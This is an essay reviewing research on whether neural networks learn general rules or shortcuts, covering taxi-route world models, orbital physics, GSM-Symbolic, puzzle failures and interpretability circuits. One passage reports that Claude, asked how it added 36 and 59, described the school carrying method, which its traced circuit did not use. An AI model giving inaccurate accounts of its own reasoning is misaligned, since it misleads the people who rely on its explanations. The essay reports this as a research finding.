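It is hard to say what a complete grasp of a literary technique would include, but knowledge of Manhattan's streets can be checked against a correct map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi trips between the borough's 4,580 intersections. Each set of directions contained a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "east" or "north". The models never saw a map.

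The models seemed to have worked out a map of the streets. A model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route between a new pair of places 97% of the time, and nearly all its moves followed real streets.

Legal moves are weak evidence, however. The researchers describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

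They therefore used a stricter test. When two trips reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves are possible from there on, so a system that tracked its position on a map would treat them alike. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and another trained on random wanderings through the city scored 0.50.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the second model's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To test whether random errors could explain this, they took correct directions and added random errors at the model's own error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

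The problem showed up when the shortest-route model had to take detours. With a 1% chance of each move being replaced by a random legal one, the share of trips it completed fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, the share fell to 8%. The training trips averaged about 38 moves, and at the 1% rate a trip of that length has a 68% chance of having no detours. That nearly matches the share the model completed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

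The model trained on shortest routes had never seen how to recover from a wrong turn, because those routes contained none. Someone with a map wouldn't need to have seen it. The model trained on random wanderings still completed 74% of trips when three in four moves were detours, even though it was the one with the impossible map. So recovering from detours doesn't prove that a model has a consistent map either.

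#### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then gave it some further training on the force between a planet and its star. By Newton's law this is

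F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn to report the force.

The network predicted forces poorly. A program that searched for a formula to fit the network's answers found a different strange formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not depend on distance.

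As a control, they ran the same search on predictions from a method that knew the true masses and positions. The search recovered Newton's law every time, so a system could pass the test. But the control method only looked up the two most similar known cases, which is pattern matching in the terms used here. Its answers followed the law because it compared cases on the right quantities. Recovering a law from a system's answers therefore does not show that the system uses the law.

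The control also had an advantage over the network. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a small planet's orbit hardly does, so the network could not work out the mass from the positions. The researchers tried to compensate by including two true forces from each test system in the training. In another test, they rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered, and the network still did poorly.

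*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the network's input. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with its own small errors.

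What the network learned then depended on how much of the past it could see. With 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough because, for a short time step h,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration

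and in these simulations, where the star's mass never changed, the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. A network that sees 100 positions can continue the curve without working out the acceleration. It also made smaller errors over long periods, so the better predictor had learned Kepler's ellipses and not Newton's force.

The 2025 failure therefore belonged to one way of presenting the problem, and did not show what transformers in general can learn.

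Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet, with the force for ten of them, and had to estimate the other forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the estimates were poor. These models could certainly have recited Newton's law. They either failed to recognise that it applied or failed to carry out the calculations, and the test could not show which.

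### Changing the names and numbers

School mathematics problems allow a more direct check, because an examiner can change a problem's details without changing how it is solved. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models.

Many models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Google's small Gemma2-9b-it dropped from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. One possible reason for the drops is that some of the original problems were in the training data.

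Such differences are hard to interpret with only 100 original problems. A model with a 90% chance of solving each one would usually score between 84 and 96. Desi Ivanova and colleagues reanalysed the results and found the drops in score were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understood a problem would solve it whatever names it used, so the score should hardly vary. This is a reasonable description of an ideal reasoner, but they did not test how closely people come to it.

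Arithmetic errors also explain some of the fall. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its calculations right in the original problems and 98.3% in the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference accounts for about two of the eight percentage points.

Making the problems longer had a much clearer effect on some models. Adding two conditions to each problem lowered Gemma2-9b-it's score from 79.1% to 41.8%. But OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.7% without the extra conditions and 94% with them, so not every 2024 model had this weakness.

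#### Five small kiwis

All the models did worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With remarks like this, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. These falls are too large to be explained by chance or arithmetic mistakes.

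Pattern matching is a good explanation for why models use irrelevant numbers in word problems. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, and a phrase like "but five of them" often leads to a subtraction. But children pick up the same habit. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 pupils aged seven to nine that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six combined the numbers and gave an age. They probably did not believe that the animals determined the captain's age, but they had learned that a teacher's problem has an answer and that you find it by using the numbers. A model trained on such problems may have learned the same thing about what questioners want.

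### Knowing the rule and still failing

A 2025 dispute about puzzles showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks a rule or has trouble carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, using puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short rule works for any number of discs: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

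The models did well with a few discs, but their success rate fell sharply beyond about eight and eventually reached zero. Near that point they also started writing less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general methods for solving problems.

Critics replied that the models had to list every move, and the puzzle takes 255 moves with eight discs and 32,767 with 15. A system that knows the rule and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, even though its rule and error rate stay the same.

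The limit on answer length explains less of the failure. The main models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At ten tokens a move, all 4,095 moves of the 12-disc puzzle would fit, though with little room left for reasoning. The models were already failing with fewer discs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a test in which models had to write a program that prints the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing them. In what the paper calls preliminary testing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models nearly always succeeded. They could evidently produce the rule, but programs for this puzzle appear in many textbooks, so the result does not show that the models worked it out themselves.

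Another result from the original study supports the critics. Giving the models an explicit procedure for solving the puzzle did not help them. Shojaee and colleagues rightly regarded this as a further weakness, but a system that fails just as often when given the rule can't be failing because it lacks the rule.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles were also impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can never get across, so a model that failed to solve such a puzzle had made no mistake.

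Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The length of the solution can't explain this. Shojaee and her colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training. River Crossing may also be harder because it has no rule for finding the next move as short as Tower of Hanoi's, so a solver has to search.

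#### Expecting machines to fail as people do

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against anthropocentric bias, or judging machines by standards that hold only for people. One form is to assume every failure shows a lack of competence without checking for other causes. Another is to dismiss a machine's method because people don't use it. Expecting a machine's abilities to cluster the way human abilities do is a similar mistake.

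Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, because people tend to learn both by reading haiku and counting syllables. A language model may have been trained on thousands of definitions, but it processes text in pieces that don't match syllables and has not been trained on speech. It would not be surprising if it defined haiku very well but counted their syllables poorly. The poor counting would be a real gap in its grasp of haiku, but it wouldn't show that its knowledge of the definition was fake.

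This also affects the argument about keystones. Mancoridis and colleagues say that success on an exam may not show the same understanding in a machine as in a person, because machines can misunderstand in ways people don't. By the same reasoning, a mistake that would prove a person's ignorance may be much weaker evidence that a machine is ignorant. The model may contain a general rule that a competing mechanism overrides on certain inputs.

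### Right answers by a shortcut

Success can be as misleading as failure. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A 1904 committee found no trickery, and Hans could answer even when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and found that Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it and nearly always wrong otherwise.

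Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they did.

Hans had learned a shortcut, a way to get right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. It worked for sums he had never seen, so testing him on new sums alone could not reveal it. In one sense Hans had learned a general rule, but it was about people's posture rather than numbers.

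Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a similar case in 2019. An image classifier seemed good at recognising horses, but many of the horse photographs in its training set had a photographer's tag in the corner, and the classifier had learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. An ordinary held-out test had not revealed this because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

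### Designing a fair test

A fair comparison between people and machines must give both the same chance to succeed. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen re-examined a study in which people had done better than language models on sentences nested inside one another. Only the people had received training first. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences.

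Machines also allow controls that are impossible with people. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a model, over repeated runs, with a copy that differs only in what the experimenter wants to study. For the Tower of Hanoi, one copy could work out the moves while the other transcribed a correct list of the same length. If both made mistakes equally often, difficulty in solving the puzzle would not explain the mistakes.

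They also borrow a precaution from clinical psychologists, who check whether a patient was trying before treating a low score on a memory test as evidence of poor memory. On a test with two options per question, guessing gives about 50%, so someone who scores far below that probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, similarly conclude from animal research that failing to detect an ability does not prove it is absent.

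With such controls in place, an examiner can change the surface of a problem and keep its structure, as GSM-Symbolic did with names and numbers. The right method stays the same, so a system that uses it should keep succeeding. But steady performance alone is weak evidence that a system uses the right method. Cherep and colleagues describe two kinds of controller for simulated walking robots that scored about equally well on standard tests. One had learned to walk using its sensors, and the other repeated a fixed rhythm. When the sensors became unreliable, the first did much worse, while the second performed as before because it had never used them.

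The examiner therefore also has to change the structure and keep the surface, so that the right answer changes while the problem looks almost the same. The kiwi problem needs only a few different words:

| What happened to five of Sunday's kiwis | Correct answer | Always subtract the five | Always ignore the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were smaller than average | 190 | 185 | 190 |
| Oliver ate them | 185 | 185 | 190 |

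Each shortcut solves only one of the two problems. A model that had learned to ignore every remark would get full marks on a test where all the remarks were irrelevant. A model could still solve both problems with the rule "subtract whatever Oliver eats", so the examiner might add a third, in which he eats five kiwis from someone else's basket.

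## What has been found inside neural networks?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what procedures a neural network's weights carry out. A visitor to an enlarged calculating machine could tell from its moving parts whether it was adding or fetching answer cards. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over that visitor because they can record every number a network computes on the way to an answer, change any of them, and run the network again with everything else the same. But the procedures are hard to identify because nobody designed them and a large model has billions of unlabelled weights.

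### Features, circuits and interventions

While a language model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. A feature is a direction in these numbers that represents some property of the input. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the list, and the weighted sum shows how active the feature is. Researchers look for directions rather than single numbers because one number often changes in response to several unrelated things.

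Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge by name or by a description such as "the colored bridge in SF". It also responded to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. It was most active only when the input involved that particular bridge, so it was not just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

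A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out an identifiable procedure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, as it completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The model also used a more direct route to "Austin" alongside this two-step one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that language models typically have such parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others.

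In an intervention, researchers change something inside a system to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If Claude worked out the state first, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital it names. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar sentence about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

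This is stronger evidence than any number of observations that the Texas features are active when the answer is "Austin". A feature could track Texas perfectly without contributing to the answer. Similarly, a speedometer tracks a car's speed, but holding the needle at zero does not stop the car. Only changing the feature can show whether the rest of the network uses it.

Some interventions provide stronger evidence than others. Damaging almost any part of a network can make its answers worse, so a wrong answer after an intervention is weak evidence of what the damaged part did. "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence because it is the right answer to a different question, as the hypothesis predicted. The strength of the change matters too. When Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This proves that the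 feature can affect what Claude writes, but it may not show what the feature does at ordinary strength, because the network was in such an abnormal state.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation so far of how a network solves a task is for modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

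Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, or about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got all its training questions right but did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on, as a lookup table with 3,800 entries would. After about 10,000 passes through the same training questions, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

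#### The method

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It gives the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once when k is 1 and 14 times when k is 14. The network represents the angle wa by its two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.

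It then combines the coordinates to get those of the total angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is highest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. The score therefore peaks when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, which is when c is the right answer.

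A 12-hour clock makes the numbers easy to follow. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270°, with coordinates 0 and −1, and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates −0.866 and 0.5. The total angle has these coordinates:

cosine: 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine: (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These coordinates belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The angles add up to 420°, but a full turn doesn't change the coordinates, so no separate step is needed to find the remainder. The score for 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. The score for 3 is 0.866, and the score for 8, on the opposite side of the clock, is −1.

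#### Why one circle is not enough

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.998, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the numbers next to it. Networks of this kind use exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, and this one would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 to make the right answer 100 times as probable as either neighbour.

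Choosing another frequency does not help, because it only changes which wrong answers come close. With k equal to 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full 113. But different frequencies have different near misses, so the network adds up the scores from several of them. It used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Three of these are enough to show the effect:

| Frequency k | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
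|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 3 | −0.41 | 1.30 |

Frequency 35 rules out the answer that is off by 8 but hardly affects the one that is off by 16. Frequency 52 lowers the score of that second answer. Only the right answer gets the full score at every frequency.

#### Testing the explanation

The formulas closely fitted the network's internal activity, but this was only a correlation, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse. Removing everything else improved them, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

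Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used different frequencies but the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

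#### From memory to rule

The change inside the network was gradual, although the jump in its test score looked like a sudden insight. Nanda and colleagues tested how well versions of the network saved throughout training answered the training questions without the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, but its score on new questions hardly changed. That score rose sharply only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded.

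The memorised answers faded because the training procedure also pulled all the weights towards zero. This favoured the trigonometric circuit, which could answer every question with smaller weights than the memorised answers needed. Without this pull or something similar, the network never generalised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorising and generalising circuits as the two important families in this task.

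So for thousands of training passes, the network contained much of a general rule but failed most of its test questions because the answers it had memorised interfered with the rule. An examiner who saw only the test scores would have called it a lookup table.

The finished network belongs near the top of the scale from lookup to general rule. It still contains a table, which gives the position of each of the 113 numbers on each circle. But the table is one part of a procedure that covers far more cases than the table has entries, like the table of single-digit sums used by Levesque's man in the room. The rule is narrow. The network does not take the size of the clock, 113, as an input, so nobody can ask it to add on a clock of a different size. The network also did not learn from few examples, since it saw almost a third of all possible questions thousands of times.

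### One adder for numbers, months and hours

Language models also arrange some concepts in circles. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with public weights, the internal activity for the months forms a circle in calendar order, as does the activity for the days of the week. One guess is that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round the circle of months.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that a model works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism to add ordinary numbers, days of the week and hours on a 24-hour clock.

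They established this mainly by patching, which means copying internal activity from one prompt into another. First they looked for where the model combines the month with the number of months. They copied the activity that carried the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", and the model then answered "December", which is two months after October. This worked nearly every time when they copied the activity just before one step in the model's 18th layer and much less often just after it, so the model evidently combines the two at that step.

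They then copied the result of that step between different kinds of question. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to questions about months, and activity from "six months after August" made it answer 14 to ordinary sums. The copied activity also produced the separate answers 9 and 21. Both would be September if counted as months, so the model was not yet working with months at that step.

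The same method showed that Llama often computes the right sum even when it gives the wrong month. Llama answers every question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when the count runs past December. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patched activity still produced the correct sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) 63% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in turning 30 into June rather than in the addition, which no ordinary test of the model's answers would have shown.

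#### Twenty-eight neurons

Just 28 neurons, or units of the network, do most of the adding in the 18th layer. They make up about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Adding months depends on 16 of them, and adding weekdays depends on 15. When Feucht and colleagues switched off all 28, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in that part of the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%.

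The neurons work in groups, one for each size of circle: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. When the model adds 18 and 4, the group for 2 encodes that the total is even, the group for 5 that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the group for 10 that it ends in 2. The larger circles narrow down the size of the total. This method is similar to the small network's, except that the circles suit a decimal system. If the model had a separate method for months or weekdays, one would expect circles with 12 or 7 positions, but there are none.

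When the researchers copied the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The grouping probably explains this error. All six circle sizes divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

A neuron that only registers whether a total is odd looks like one of the heuristics that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found in language models. Switching off the two neurons that track odd and even made Llama less certain, and it gave more weight to neighbouring wrong answers. The 28 neurons are more than a collection of separate tricks because their partial answers combine to determine a single total, in the same way for every kind of question.

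That makes the adder close to a general rule. It is also abstraction as defined here, because "August" and "Friday" share no surface features with each other or with the numerals 8 and 5, which the model uses in their place when it adds. But the later step that turns 14 into February is less reliable, and the researchers did not determine how it works. They also studied only one model.

The circle of months is a good example of a misleading correlation. It was clearly present in the model where the month appeared in the question, but missing from the place where the model did the addition. A circle for the answer appeared there only several layers later. Someone who found the circle of months and looked no further would have been wrong about how the model did the addition.

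### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a different method when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. The first adds something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The second uses only the last digits. It has features for pairs of digits, and the feature for 6 and 9 activates one for totals that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

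The estimate does not have to be exact, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95. The method also avoids carrying, because the estimate already includes anything a carry would add.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same circuit as before, with no sign of this method. In their explanation, Claude learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text but learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its weights, and nothing made its description match its method. This is a reason for caution about experiments that ask models for the rule behind an answer, such as those with the ConceptARC puzzles.

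The features for pairs of last digits are what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup table. They are also used where no sum is written. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 plus 9.

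Claude's addition lies between a set of heuristics and a general rule. It combines a small lookup table with a rough estimate, which works for any two-digit numbers if the estimate is close enough. The model uses the same parts for sums, references and tables of astronomical measurements, so it has not simply memorised each kind of text. But this circuit would not obviously extend to 20-digit numbers, though the school method handles them with no new rules.

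### An unstated diagnosis

In the same study, Claude read about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, Claude suggested visual disturbances.

That question makes sense if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine. Protein in the urine was Claude's second most likely answer. Features for a rival explanation, gallbladder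 and bile duct disorders, were also active.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features, and Claude's most likely question changed to whether the woman had lost her appetite, a common symptom of the rival disorders. So the model had used the diagnosis to choose its original question, rather than going straight from the listed symptoms to a familiar follow-up. Without that diagnosis, it used the next candidate.

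This rules out simple lookup, but it is weak evidence of a general rule for making diagnoses. Each link, from pregnancy and high blood pressure to preeclampsia and from there to visual disturbances, could be an association the model memorised from medical texts. A doctor who understood the principle would choose the question that best separates the possible diagnoses. Claude suggested asking about chest pain in another case, that of a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, but the researchers could not tell whether it had compared the diagnoses in this way. The finding is therefore best classed as a chain of heuristics.

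Another experiment in the study gives better evidence of an abstract relation. Claude completed sentences in English, French and Chinese with the opposite of "small". Much of the circuit was the same in all three languages, including features for the idea of an opposite. When the researchers replaced these with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time. A relation that applies to words in three languages does not depend on their surface features. The model must still have memorised which words are opposites, so this is a general operation that works on stored facts.

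The intervention needed about four times the normal activity to take effect, which may mean the researchers had found only some of the features involved. They also chose their examples from the cases where their methods worked. They estimate that their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The findings show that such mechanisms exist in Claude, but not how much of its work depends on them.

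### Rules from examples in the prompt

None of these circuits shows how a model picks up a new rule from a few examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama3-70B, a larger relative of the model that adds months. They used the ABA and ABB patterns from the experiments with infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of arbitrary words, such as

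lamp fish lamp

rope moon rope

cake tree …

The model gave the right word, here "cake", 95% of the time. Since the words were random, no familiar phrase could have supplied it.

The mechanism consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one position in a text to another. Three kinds of head work in sequence:

- In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" look back from the last word of each finished example to the place where the same word came before. They pass on mainly the position, and not the word. The second "lamp" is thus marked as a repeat of the first item.
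- In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" collect these marks from the finished examples and predict that the missing word should also repeat the first item.
- In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the first item of the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "lamp fish lamp" and "fish lamp lamp", where the final word is the same but repeats the first item in one and the second item in the other. When they copied the activity of individual heads from one prompt to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that the other rule required. Since the final word was the same, the copied activity must have carried its role. To test the retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped the words of the unfinished example.

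They also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to cause a similar drop.

This mechanism is close to the general-rule end of the scale, at least for patterns this simple. It works on words that have nothing in common with those in the examples, and the marks act as the variables that Marcus thought infants must have, though nobody built them into the network. The marks are not perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads also pass on some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the content of a problem sometimes affects how well language models reason, as it does with people.

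#### Where the mechanism comes from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns, with one example in each prompt, to find out when such a mechanism develops. They estimated the internal code for each rule by averaging a network's activity over many prompts. They then swapped the codes for ABA and ABB and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

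One experiment compared two kinds of network. Some were trained on words that could appear as either A or B. Others were trained on words that always appeared as A or always as B, so they could learn which words to choose without learning the patterns. Both kinds scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but swapping the codes showed that they used different methods. The swap changed 98% of the answers in the first kind and almost none in the second.

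A better behavioural test could sometimes reveal it too. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the words, networks trained on fixed roles failed if their vocabulary had only 100 words, but handled the reversal if it was larger. Fixed roles in the training data therefore do not always prevent a network from learning the rule.

Variety in the training data generally mattered more than the design of the network. With a vocabulary of 100 words, swapping the codes changed only 5% of the answers when there were two patterns to learn, but 95% when there were ten. A simple network with no attention heads also developed an internal code that passed this test, although how it worked remains unknown. The transformers reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They had symbol abstraction heads, but applied the rule to the new words by a different method.

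Some networks with small vocabularies reached high scores without the code and developed it only after much more training. The network that learned modular addition similarly memorised first and generalised later. Swapping the codes had almost no effect in networks trained on 200 different prompts, but it changed every answer in networks trained on 100,000 or more.

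## Does looking inside settle the question?

The networks trained on ABA and ABB patterns used different methods but scored equally well, and researchers discovered the difference only by intervening inside them. Internal evidence can therefore reveal differences that test scores don't. But researchers have to choose which parts of a network to examine and how to interpret them, and several recent results show how much freedom they have in doing so.

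### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns the colour at that point, and together these colours make up the picture.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation, which differed slightly from them. The site set no target, and users followed whatever interested them. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture but new random weights, then trained it in the usual way until its picture was effectively identical to the first network's.

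Because the only input is a position, the researchers could also draw the activity of every unit as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later units added features such as the eyes and mouth to the skull as a whole. The pictures from the trained network were patchworks of irregular shapes, and their left and right halves did not match until the final layer.

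Suppose one program draws an eye wherever the distance from the centre line is 3 cm, and another draws one eye 3 cm to the left and a second eye 3 cm to the right. The faces are identical, but changing a 3 to a 4 moves both eyes in the first program and only one in the second.

Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in each of the two networks. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and changing another made it wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. They chose which examples to print, but they published all the others too.

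Asking about points in the picture could not have distinguished these networks. Their answers might differ for points beyond its edge, but the clearest difference is in what happens when their weights change. That matters for learning because training changes the weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) follows up this idea and finds that networks organised like the bred one are less prone to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

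Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" and suspect that large language models have similar faults. For example, in all three trials, GPT-3 counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. As the researchers acknowledge, its correct answers can't show whether it had learned a single method of counting or just more separate cases.

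The skull example is weak evidence about language models. A network that draws one picture gains little from representing symmetry only once, but a language model has to add in thousands of contexts, so a shared mechanism is more useful to it. Llama uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months and hours, which shows that ordinary training can produce such a mechanism.

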